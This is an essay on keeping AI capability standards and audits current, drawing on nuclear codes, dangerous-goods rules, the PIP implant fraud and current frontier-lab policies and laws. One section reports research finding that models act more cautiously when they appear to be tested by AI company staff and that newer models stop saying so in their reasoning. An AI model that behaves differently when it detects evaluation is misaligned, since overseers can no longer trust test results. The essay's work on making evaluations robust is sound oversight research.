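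Approval takes years even when there is little to dispute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2021-2022 Code Editions* (2024) gives the dates for one edition, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives the schedule for the next as of September.

| Step | 2021 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
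| ASME publishes | Mid-2021 | 1 July 2023 |
| NRC proposes approval | 8 August 2023 | 27 February 2026 |
| NRC approves | In effect from 30 September 2024 | Final rule planned for 20 January 2027 |
| Total delay | About three years and three months | More than three and a half years |

If the NRC keeps to this schedule, the newest approved edition will be five and a half years old just before the NRC replaces it, and ASME will have published two newer editions. This does little harm in nuclear engineering, because new editions rarely change the code's general approach, but an AI classification five years out of date would be useless.

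Licensees also need to know when a new edition applies to equipment they already have. The edition that governs construction depends on the date of the plant's construction permit and normally stays the same, but licensees have to update their inspection programmes to newer editions. They used to do this every ten years, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2024) allowed those using recent editions to wait for up to two inspection intervals.

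A released AI model is more like a plant under inspection than one under construction. Its developer cannot easily retrain it for each new edition, but it may become more capable in practice as people find better tools and instructions for it. A capability standard should therefore require developers to reassess models that are still in use.

### Code cases

In June 1915, months after publishing the first edition of its code, ASME set up a procedure for issuing rulings between editions. These rulings, called code cases, usually offer an alternative to one of the code's requirements, such as a new material or welding method. Code cases first covered nuclear power in 1956, so engineers could start building reactors under the code without waiting for the nuclear section that ASME added seven years later.

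The NRC reviews code cases separately and publishes lists of those it accepts, accepts with conditions and rejects. A plant does not have to use an accepted case, but a plant that uses one must follow all its provisions or ask the NRC for permission to depart from them.

The NRC also has rules for ending the use of a code case, which its *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Unconditioned Code Cases* (2025) explains. Once the NRC lists a case as annulled, no plant can start using it, but plants that already use it for inspections can usually continue until they next update their programme. If experience shows that the method was inadequate, the NRC amends its regulation to withdraw approval.

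In September 2025 the NRC introduced a faster route for uncontroversial cases. It published its approval as a final rule that would take effect in four months unless someone submitted a serious objection. The NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 26 January. Four months is much shorter than three years, but it doesn't include the earlier review. Some of the cases came from supplements to the 2021 edition, so ASME had probably published them at least two and a half years before.

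States use simpler procedures. In Nebraska, a code case applies as soon as ASME publishes it unless the chief boiler inspector announces an objection, according to the National Board's *Tabulation of ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Codes* (2024). This procedure is fast but relies on one official to notice a bad ruling.

### The dangerous goods list

The United Nations' recommendations on transporting dangerous goods separate the parts that should stay the same from the parts that have to change. They sort goods into nine classes by type of hazard, such as explosives, gases and flammable liquids. A separate list gives each substance or article a four-digit number and sets rules for packing and labelling it. Petrol, for example, is number 1203 in Class 3, flammable liquids. A separate manual describes many of the classification tests.

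The classes have hardly changed in decades, but a UN committee revises the list every two years. In December 2022 it agreed on new entries for sodium-ion batteries, which manufacturers were starting to sell in quantity. The committee put them with lithium-ion batteries in Class 9, which covers miscellaneous dangers, so it did not need a new class.

A company can ship a new chemical before the committee knows about it. A liquid generally belongs in Class 3 if its flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour can ignite, is 60 °C or lower. The shipper measures the flash point and, if the liquid has no entry of its own, uses a general one such as "flammable liquid, not otherwise specified". The rules can therefore cover new substances that are not yet on the list.

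The UN text is a recommendation. It becomes binding through national law and through international rules for sea, air, road and rail. Other bodies update those international rules on the same two-year cycle. The European road agreement included the sodium-ion entries from 1 January 2025, two years after the UN committee agreed on them, and carriers could keep using the old rules until the end of June. Countries that cannot wait for an update can agree among themselves on a temporary exception to the road rules. The exception lasts at most five years and ends sooner if an amendment deals with the matter.

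### Four ways to keep a capability standard current

#### A register of precursors and tests

The committee could publish stable definitions of the high-impact capabilities and their levels, and keep the precursory capabilities and tests in a separate register. Each register entry would list the definition it supports, the version of the test, the score needed for each level and the date of the next review. A company would cite a dated edition of the definitions, but cite the register without a date so that the latest version always applies. Only the register's maintainers could then change the company's obligations without its consent, and they could not rewrite the definitions.

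This division is harder to maintain in AI than in chemistry. The definition of a flammable liquid contains a number, so a new way of measuring flash point has to agree with the old one. A definition such as "can take over a defended network" has no such number, so whoever chooses the test networks largely sets the threshold. Before replacing a test, the maintainers should run the same models through the old and new versions and publish any differences in the resulting levels.

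#### Interim rulings

Between updates, an independent panel could correct faults or settle ambiguities, much as ASME does with code cases. A code case normally gives engineers another option, but some AI rulings would have to be binding. If the panel ruled that a test had missed a dangerous capability, the ruling would have to apply even to companies that would prefer to ignore it.

#### Scheduled expiry

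Each test could expire after a year unless the maintainers renewed it. ISO already limits the life of its provisional documents, but its three-year limit is too long for an AI test. The standard also has to specify what happens when a test expires. Otherwise a company could claim that it had no valid test and therefore no threshold. A cautious default would let no model drop below its existing level, and would move any model with a perfect score on the expired test up a level until its developer showed that it belonged lower.

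#### A rule for loosening

A new edition might lower a model's level although the model has not changed. The old threshold may have been too strict, but companies with expensive safeguards would also have a motive to press for the change. The standard could tell companies to apply the higher of the two results for the time being:

level to apply = the higher of (level under the old edition, level under the new edition)

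A stricter edition would then take effect at once, and a looser one only after independent reviewers had accepted the reasons for it. The reviewers should have a deadline, perhaps six months, to publish a decision. Without a deadline, companies could wait as long as the nuclear inspectors did. The rule also means running two sets of tests during the review, which could be expensive at the upper levels.

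### When a test saturates after six months

Suppose a committee publishes a standard on 1 January. Level 3 covers a model that can take over a defended company network unaided, and Level 4 covers one that can do so while a competent security team responds. To pass the Level 3 test, a model must take over ten of 20 simulated networks that have no security team. The committee has not written a test for Level 4 because no model seems close.

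By 1 July, every leading model takes over all 20 networks. Model B would beat a live security team and Model A would not, but both get a perfect score and count as Level 3. Model B's developer therefore applies weaker safeguards than the model needs.

Assume that a new edition takes 18 months, as on ISO's fastest track, and that a company citing a dated edition needs another three months to update its policy. Building a suitable test takes five months, the time the AI Security Institute spent designing and securing its hardened network. A panel needs one month to rule.

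| Arrangement | What happens | How long Model B stays at Level 3 after 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Dated reference, tests in the standard | The committee publishes a new edition, then the company adopts it | 21 months |
| Undated reference, tests in the standard | The new edition applies on publication | 18 months |
| Register | The maintainers add a test with live defenders, which moves up Model B but not Model A | 5 months |
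| Interim ruling | The panel treats perfect scorers as Level 4 unless they fail against live defenders | 1 month |
| Expiry after one year | The test lapses, and the default moves both models up | 6 months |

Switching from a dated to an undated reference saves only three months, because for most of the delay there is no new edition to refer to. If a regulator had incorporated the standard and took as long to adopt the new edition as the NRC took to adopt ASME's 2021 edition, the delay would be much longer, and Model B would stay at Level 3 for nearly five years.

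The panel's ruling is the quickest arrangement but also the least precise. It would put Model A at Level 4 too, and the developer would have to pay for a trial against live defenders to bring it back down. That seems acceptable for a few months. A proper test in the register could then replace the ruling, and the expiry date would force a decision if the panel and the maintainers both did nothing.

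The rule on loosening would matter if the maintainers also replaced the 20 networks with harder ones but kept the pass mark at ten. Suppose Model C took over 12 of the old networks and takes over 6 of the new ones. Its rating would drop to Level 2 even though the model had not changed, but the rule keeps it at Level 3 until reviewers decide whether the old networks were too easy or the new ones are too hard.

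The maintainers could shorten the five-month wait by starting the next test before the current one saturates, for example when the best model first takes over half the networks. They would sometimes finish a test a year before anyone needed it. But in this example models went from passing the test to saturating it within six months, so waiting for a perfect score would mean starting too late.

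## Checking which level a model has reached

An up-to-date test is useful only if someone runs it properly and others can trust the result. Engineers have long had ways to arrange this for valves and boilers, but they also know from experience that an inspector can visit a factory for years without examining its products.

### Who tests, and who examines the testers

In conformity assessment, OpenAI would be the first party if it tested its own model. A bank that tested the model before buying access would be the second party, and an assessor independent of both would be the third.

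First-party assessment can be enough when the hazard is small. Under EU law, manufacturers can declare that most of their own equipment for Zone 2, where explosive gas is rare, meets the requirements, but equipment for Zone 0, where the gas is present often or continuously, needs assessment by an independent notified body. An AI developer knows its model better than anyone else and can test it earlier, but it also has a financial reason to prefer a low result.

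An accreditation body checks whether an assessor is competent and impartial, using different standards for different kinds of work. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories, while ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers organisations that certify management systems. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore does not show that a firm is competent to take measurements.

Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories and compares their results. AI testers could do this with an open-weight model. If five teams applied the same standard to it and reported three different levels, either the standard or some of the teams' testing would need to be improved.

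An accreditation body would first need a standard to hold AI testers to. Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard exists for rigorously auditing the most powerful models (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. To certify the company, an outside auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records. The auditor normally returns every year and repeats the full assessment every third year.

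The auditor does not have to test a model, and the standard contains no capability thresholds. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certificate from Schellman, an assessment firm. Anthropic tests its models for dangerous capabilities, but the certificate does not depend on the results.

A test report is narrower in scope. It might record that one version of a model passed 46 of 100 specified tasks with specified tools, but it gives no assurance that the company will test its next model or act on the score. Customers need the test report to judge how dangerous a model is and the certificate to judge whether the company is well run, and confusing the two has harmed people in another industry.

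### The implants behind the certificate

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that made silicone breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification firm, was its notified body from 1997. PIP submitted a design that used medical-grade silicone, then filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008. It announced every visit, so the staff had time to hide the evidence. In those ten years it never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant examined. French inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court later sent the company's founder to prison for fraud, and TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

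Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. They had to take all necessary steps only when they had evidence that a device might not comply. Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June. But in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

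Under the duty the Court described, a notified body had to investigate once it had evidence of a problem, but a body that never examined the records or the product was unlikely to find such evidence.

The EU had already begun to change the rules. In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits, and Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021, made them compulsory at least once every five years. The notified body must also test samples of the product. For the highest-risk devices, including breast implants, it must check, where appropriate, that the amount of material the manufacturer bought matches the number of finished devices, a check that could have exposed PIP. A lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

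Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this arrangement can affect what assessors report. Factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. A team of economists that included Esther Duflo assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The team changed several things at once, so payment may account for only part of the improvement.

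In the PIP case, the duties the auditor lacked seem at least as important as the fee. An auditor on a government salary would probably also have missed the fraud if they had announced every visit and never opened an implant.

An AI assessor could have duties similar to those in the new EU rules:

- **Test the product that customers use.** The assessor compares the model it tested with the one the company has released, since a developer could submit a weaker version.
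- **Test without warning.** Once a model is on sale, the assessor can buy access under another name.
- **Match inputs to outputs.** The assessor compares the company's computing records with the models it has declared. A large training run that matches no declared model needs an explanation.

### When the score is close to the threshold

Even an honest assessor can have trouble deciding which side of a threshold a model is on. Suppose that a model reaches Level 3 if it would succeed at 50% or more of a broad class of tasks. The assessor gives it 100 of these tasks, and it passes 46. The uncertainty from having tried only 100 tasks is

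standard error = √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.05

95% interval = 0.46 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or roughly 36% to 56%

A plain cut-off does not take the interval into account. Under this rule, the model is below Level 3 because 46 is less than 50, so its developer needs no further safeguards.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires an accredited laboratory that declares a pass or fail to use a documented decision rule, which specifies how it allows for uncertainty. One common rule adds a guard band, a margin between the threshold and the result needed to pass. Here, a margin equal to the 95% uncertainty is about 10 percentage points. The assessor then places a model below Level 3 only if it passes 40 tasks or fewer, and firmly in Level 3 only if it passes 60 or more. If a model passes 46 tasks, the assessor cannot place it below Level 3.

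The two rules make different mistakes, as the chance of clearing a model shows.

| Model's true success rate | Cleared by the plain cut-off (49 or fewer passes) | Cleared with the guard band (40 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, so below Level 3 | 82% | 18% |
| 50%, so just in Level 3 | 46% | 3% |
| 55%, so in Level 3 | 13% | 0.2% |

With the plain cut-off, a model exactly at the threshold has almost an even chance of being wrongly cleared and released from the safeguards. A developer could also repeat the test and report the best outcome. The guard band nearly eliminates the chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold, but it also fails to clear most models with a true rate of 45%. That seems reasonable when the risk is biological weapons, because unnecessary safeguards cost money but can be removed later.

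More tasks would narrow the margin. If the model kept passing 46%, the assessor would need about 600 tasks to clear it. Running that many is feasible with short questions but not with simulated networks that take months to build. For example, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at the cyber range The Last Ones, which gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65% for its success rate.

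The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample and that passing one is little evidence of passing another. If the tasks were a hundred variations on one puzzle, they would provide much less information than a hundred different puzzles, and the true interval would be wider.

AI companies already use something like a guard band. Anthropic, for example, treated an unclear result on biological weapons as a positive one for Claude Opus 4. But a company that has not specified how much evidence it needs to conclude that a model is below the threshold can decide that after seeing the score. A standard could set the margin in advance.

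It could also require a more demanding assessment when a result falls inside the guard band, with the higher level applying until the company had finished that assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of assessment that could be used in sequence, each more demanding than the last. The first compares a model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the company judged safe. The second tests for specific skills that experts think are holding attackers back. The third simulates a large part of the threat, for example by asking novices to carry out a harmless version of the laboratory work with and without the model.

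### Why a model is harder to test than a valve

A guard band allows for chance, but not for the other errors in capability tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

#### Effort

A model's score depends on how hard the tester works to draw out its abilities, whereas a relief valve opens at about the same pressure whichever competent engineer tests it. The AI Security Institute found that better tools and larger text budgets raised models' scores. A model may also refuse a dangerous task that it could do. The Frontier Model Forum advises assessors to distinguish refusals from lack of ability, because someone who steals the model or gets around its refusals can still use the ability.

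A low score therefore shows only that one tester, with one budget, did not get more out of the model. A standard could set a minimum effort, but that minimum would soon be out of date. A better rule would make assessors report how the score changed as they worked. If the last doubling of the text budget raised the score from 38% to 46%, the assessor has not found the model's limit and should not clear the model on that evidence.

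#### Leaked tasks

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, which may include the test tasks and their solutions. Suppose ten of the 100 tasks were in that text and the model passed all ten from memory. It would have passed 36 of the other 90, or 40%, so its overall score of 46% would overestimate its ability.

Test tasks that leak into a model's training text make it look more dangerous than it is, whereas too little effort makes it look safer. The two errors do not reliably cancel out. Leaks also make it harder to compare models, because a newer model may score higher only because its developer collected its training text later. Assessors can keep some tasks secret, write new ones for each round, and compare scores on old and new tasks of similar difficulty.

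#### Models that recognise the tester

A valve behaves the same way during an inspection as on any other day, but in August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that leading AI models behave differently depending on whom they appear to be talking to. Krywko recounts that the researchers changed the user's apparent identity and kept the tasks the same. When the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to give more cautious answers, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

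The differences were small on average, and a model can be cautious without hiding an ability. But assessors often are AI company employees, or look like them to a model, so they may see different behaviour than an ordinary user would. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. Assessors therefore cannot find the problem just by reading the reasoning.

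Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants assessors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not appear to detect a test. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary conversations will not reveal new problems before they happen. This objection is especially strong for dangerous capabilities, since few ordinary users ask a model to take over a network. Assessors could instead make their tests look like ordinary work. They could also train a copy of the model on a few worked solutions and treat a sudden jump in its score as a sign that the first result was too low.

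### Who checks the companies now

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks companies to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use.
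2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The commitment is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no way to enforce it.

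Under the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". That does not require the auditor to measure a model's capabilities. A company would keep its promise whether its auditor repeated some of its tests, since monitoring capabilities is among the controls, or only read the procedures and interviewed the staff, as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could.

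The companies have since agreed on dates, which the White House published on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. It must put in place minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aims to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

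The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are standards for them to apply. Each company will also set its own standards, so an auditor may certify that a company met weak ones. The signatories have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, and the industry body that three of them are planning would set qualifications for auditors.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the commitment does not yet define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs the firm that certified Anthropic's management system and would gain from stricter rules that favoured accredited firms, but the criticism is correct. Desai also warns that auditors may assess controls they helped to design, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks.

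#### How close an auditor should get

TÜV Rheinland saw too little of PIP, but an auditor can also get too close to the company it audits. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could remove secret or legally privileged material, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

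Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and drink with its staff will find it hard to criticise them. But he thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, which is difficult to arrange from outside. The EU's rule that the lead auditor must be replaced after three years partly addresses the risk of capture, though many generations of AI models appear in that time.

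Few people have the skills to check a model's level, and many of them know each other. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. METR says it takes no money from those companies. But one of its employees came from Anthropic, and a lead investigator of a security incident at OpenAI is married to someone who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. AI companies reply that their former employees are well suited to the work. Both the concern and the reply are reasonable, so assessors should at least disclose such ties before they begin.

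It would also help if assessors were not paid by the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes an institution to accredit AI assessors and fund them independently, much as the central fund did in Gujarat. It argues that safety claims about AI rely entirely on companies' own evaluations and on assessors the companies select. That is slightly too strong, because Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its own results, though it chooses which models to write about and does not certify any of them.

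#### Government testers

The American executive order of June 2026 lets companies give government security agencies access to a model for testing up to 30 days before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), participation is voluntary and the agencies have no authority under the order to approve or block a launch. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reports that some of the benchmarks were to remain confidential. Keeping the tasks secret is sensible, but customers would need to know the pass marks to understand what a good result meant.

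A weak system of outside checks could be worse than none if people trusted it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. PIP's certificate protected the company more than the public for years, because it let PIP sell implants that nobody had opened to inspect.

The companies hiring auditors this month could reduce that risk by asking for an opinion on their controls and a separate test report that states the model version, the tasks, the effort spent, the score and the decision rule. If the auditor is not competent to write the test report, the company should also hire a testing laboratory.

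## Writing the reference into a company policy

An assessor can report which level a model has reached, but the developer's own policy determines what the developer must do about it. Biological weapons are a good hazard for testing a reference to a common standard, because companies already have similar thresholds for a model's help to novices.

### Four companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on 17 April. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same biological wording as version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Microsoft's policy is also called the Frontier Governance Framework, and its wording here comes from METR's quotation of it in December 2025.

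| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | The model can stand in for the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to design and use a new weapon, with effects at least comparable to COVID-19 |
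| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | The model helps the same people enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI |
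| Microsoft | The model helps a medium-skilled person with a known threat, or an expert with a new one | The model makes a known threat much easier for a low-skilled person, or helps an expert with a highly dangerous new one |

OpenAI's wording may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI was still using the existing version to classify a model.

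Anthropic and Microsoft describe about the same person but label that person's skill differently. Anthropic regards someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, as a near-beginner, while Microsoft gives "STEM education" as an example of medium skill. OpenAI's novice has a basic *relevant* background, which might exclude a civil engineer whom Anthropic's wording would include.

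A common level could build on this shared ground. It might cover a model that, compared with the resources available in 2023, at least doubles the success rate of people with an undergraduate science degree on agreed, harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a known weapon. Every company would have to change something to use this level.

| Developer | Helping a person with basic training (known weapon) | Helping an expert team (new weapon) |
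|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace "significantly" with a number and add a baseline year | Decide whether help with only part of the process counts |
| OpenAI | Move the baseline from 2021 to 2023 | Separate new weapons from work without human help |
| Google DeepMind | Define the threshold by ability instead of expected harm | Add a threshold, since it has none for new weapons |
| Microsoft | Separate this ability from help to experts, which now shares the same level | Merge two levels, or agree on what makes a new threat "highly dangerous" |

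The lower level would need modest changes, except at Google DeepMind. The higher level would be much harder to agree on. A model that could help an expert design a new agent, but not produce or spread it, would probably reach OpenAI's higher threshold but not Anthropic's, which covers the whole process from design to use. A model that could run laboratory equipment and make a known, regulated pathogen without human help would also reach OpenAI's higher threshold, but only Anthropic's lower one, because the weapon is not new. The committee would need separate entries for novelty and for working unaided.

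The companies also disagree about how much harm counts as catastrophic. OpenAI's framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, the same figures as California law. Anthropic's higher threshold is for events on the scale of a pandemic. If a standard left "catastrophic" undefined, each company could use the word and keep its own threshold.

### What the policies already borrow

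None of these biological thresholds refers to an outside standard. OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Its information security is certified to ISO 27001, but none of these three documents defines a dangerous capability.

For safeguards, however, Anthropic and Google both use an outside scale. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published five levels of security for model weights, each meant to resist stronger attackers than the one below. Both companies point to Level 4 for a model that could replace a company's own AI researchers. For biological weapons, Google recommends a level it calls "2+", while Anthropic recommends roughly Level 4 for the higher threshold. These recommendations do not strictly conflict, because the two thresholds differ, but the shared scale lets readers see how much security each company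 has in mind.

Google adopts the goals of each RAND level but not the concrete measures that RAND lists as benchmarks, and it notes RAND's warning that the measures are not a complete standard. It also added "2+" because it wanted a level between two existing ones. Companies would probably treat a capability standard the same way, citing the names of the levels and leaving out the tests. A useful clause therefore has to cite the tests as well.

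### Which laws would give the clause force

A regulator or a contract can make a voluntary standard binding, as with medical devices and payment cards. The closest thing to a general rule for AI companies is a law that requires them to keep their own promises.

#### California

Senate Bill 53 applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must describe in its framework how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The bill does not require them to incorporate any particular standard, so OpenAI's "informed by" is probably enough.

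The law also requires developers to comply with their frameworks, which would make a citation enforceable. California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company could hardly violate a statement that its approach is "informed by" a standard, but it would clearly be in violation if it wrote "we classify every model under this standard" and then released one without classifying it.

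The clause would also have to be in the document that California enforces. Anthropic addresses the California law in a separate compliance framework, not in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI likewise uses its Frontier Governance Framework for legal purposes and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which can go further than the law. A company could therefore put the clause in its voluntary policy and leave it out of the enforceable document. Even then, it could not safely claim to follow the clause while ignoring it, because the law forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

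California still has to decide how detailed these frameworks should be. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* counts this among the choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. If the state accepts general descriptions, companies will have little legal reason to cite anything precise.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. If a company used the same clause in both states, two regulators would read it.

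Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Auditors could much more easily check whether a company had followed a named edition of the classification with published tests than whether it had correctly judged a model's help to be "meaningful".

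#### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models. If the EU adopts a harmonised standard on these duties, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet them to the extent that the standard covers them. Until then, a provider can rely on the code of practice to show that it complies. A provider that uses neither must show the European Commission that its own method is adequate.

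Signatories of the code could take their risk tiers from an outside standard. But Measure 4.1, as quoted by METR, requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. If a model reached the standard's top level, the company would have to add a level of its own to keep following the code.

The Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission would fine a provider for breaching the AI Act, not the standard, but failure to follow a cited standard would be useful evidence of a breach.

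### Where no law applies

These laws do not cover a developer with too little revenue or computing power, or one that operates entirely elsewhere. If a company puts the clause in a voluntary policy separate from the one the law requires, the clause is a promise that the company can amend, and the laws add little to it.

Companies often use their freedom to revise these policies. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. Anthropic publishes each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days after a material change to publish it and the reasons for it.

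A promise that a company can amend is still useful, because customers, employees and journalists can see when the company weakens it, and a customer can copy it into a contract. Anthropic also has a process for staff to report breaches anonymously, and commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers procedures, not outcomes, so the reviewers could find that Anthropic had skipped a classification, but they would not check whether a level was correct.

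### A model clause

The clause below assumes that a standards body has published the first edition of the classification in 2027, with stable definitions and a separate register of tests. Companies could add the clause to an existing framework or to the public-domain template that METR (2025) based on the EU code and the California law. METR does not consider that template state of the art or sufficient to make risks acceptable.

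1. Standard and edition. We classify every frontier model under the Standard, first edition, 2027, using the tests in its register on the day the assessment begins. We publish the level before we release the model.
2. Levels and safeguards. We will not release a model at Biology Level 2 or above without the safeguards in Annex A. We will not use a model at Biology Level 3, even inside the company, without those in Annex B, except to test it or to build the safeguards.
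3. Who decides. An assessor who meets the Standard's rules on independence determines the level. If the assessor cannot rule out a level, we treat the model as having reached it. Our executives may apply a higher level but not a lower one.
4. Departures. The board may allow a departure from part 2 for a named model for up to 90 days, and may renew it once. Before it takes effect, we will publish the reasons and the safeguards we will use instead. A departure does not change the model's published level.
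5. Abilities not on the list. If a model shows an ability that the Standard does not cover and that could do as much harm as a listed level, we will apply that level's safeguards at once. We will inform the Standard's maintainers within 14 days.
6. New editions. Within 90 days of a new edition, we will adopt it or publish our reasons for not doing so. If the new edition gives a model a lower level, the old level applies until independent reviewers accept the change.
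7. Withdrawal. We will give 180 days' public notice before we stop using the Standard or weaken this clause. The clause will continue to apply to any model that we released or began training before the notice period ended.

#### Standard and edition

The company promises to follow definitions it has already read, but accepts new tests as the maintainers add them. Fixing the date that determines which tests apply stops the company from choosing an easier set after seeing the results.

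In its policy's first year, Anthropic replaced some of the placeholder autonomy tests written into the policy with ones it considered better. It then found that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first, which it disclosed in October 2024. With a separate register, a company can use better tests without rewriting its policy.

#### Levels and safeguards

The standard defines Level 2, and the company writes Annex A, as Pistillo proposed. Annex A could contain the measures that Anthropic already promises at its lower biological threshold, including software that blocks dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass it, rewards for people who find ways around it, and security for the model weights. Anthropic lets the details change as long as the protection is at least as strong, and an annex could do the same.

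The clause has to be worded as a commitment, not as a recommendation to the industry. GovAI explains that the biological safeguards are among those Anthropic promises regardless of what competitors do, so the clause belongs with them.

#### Who decides

The companies currently decide for themselves. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI describes its decision as a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

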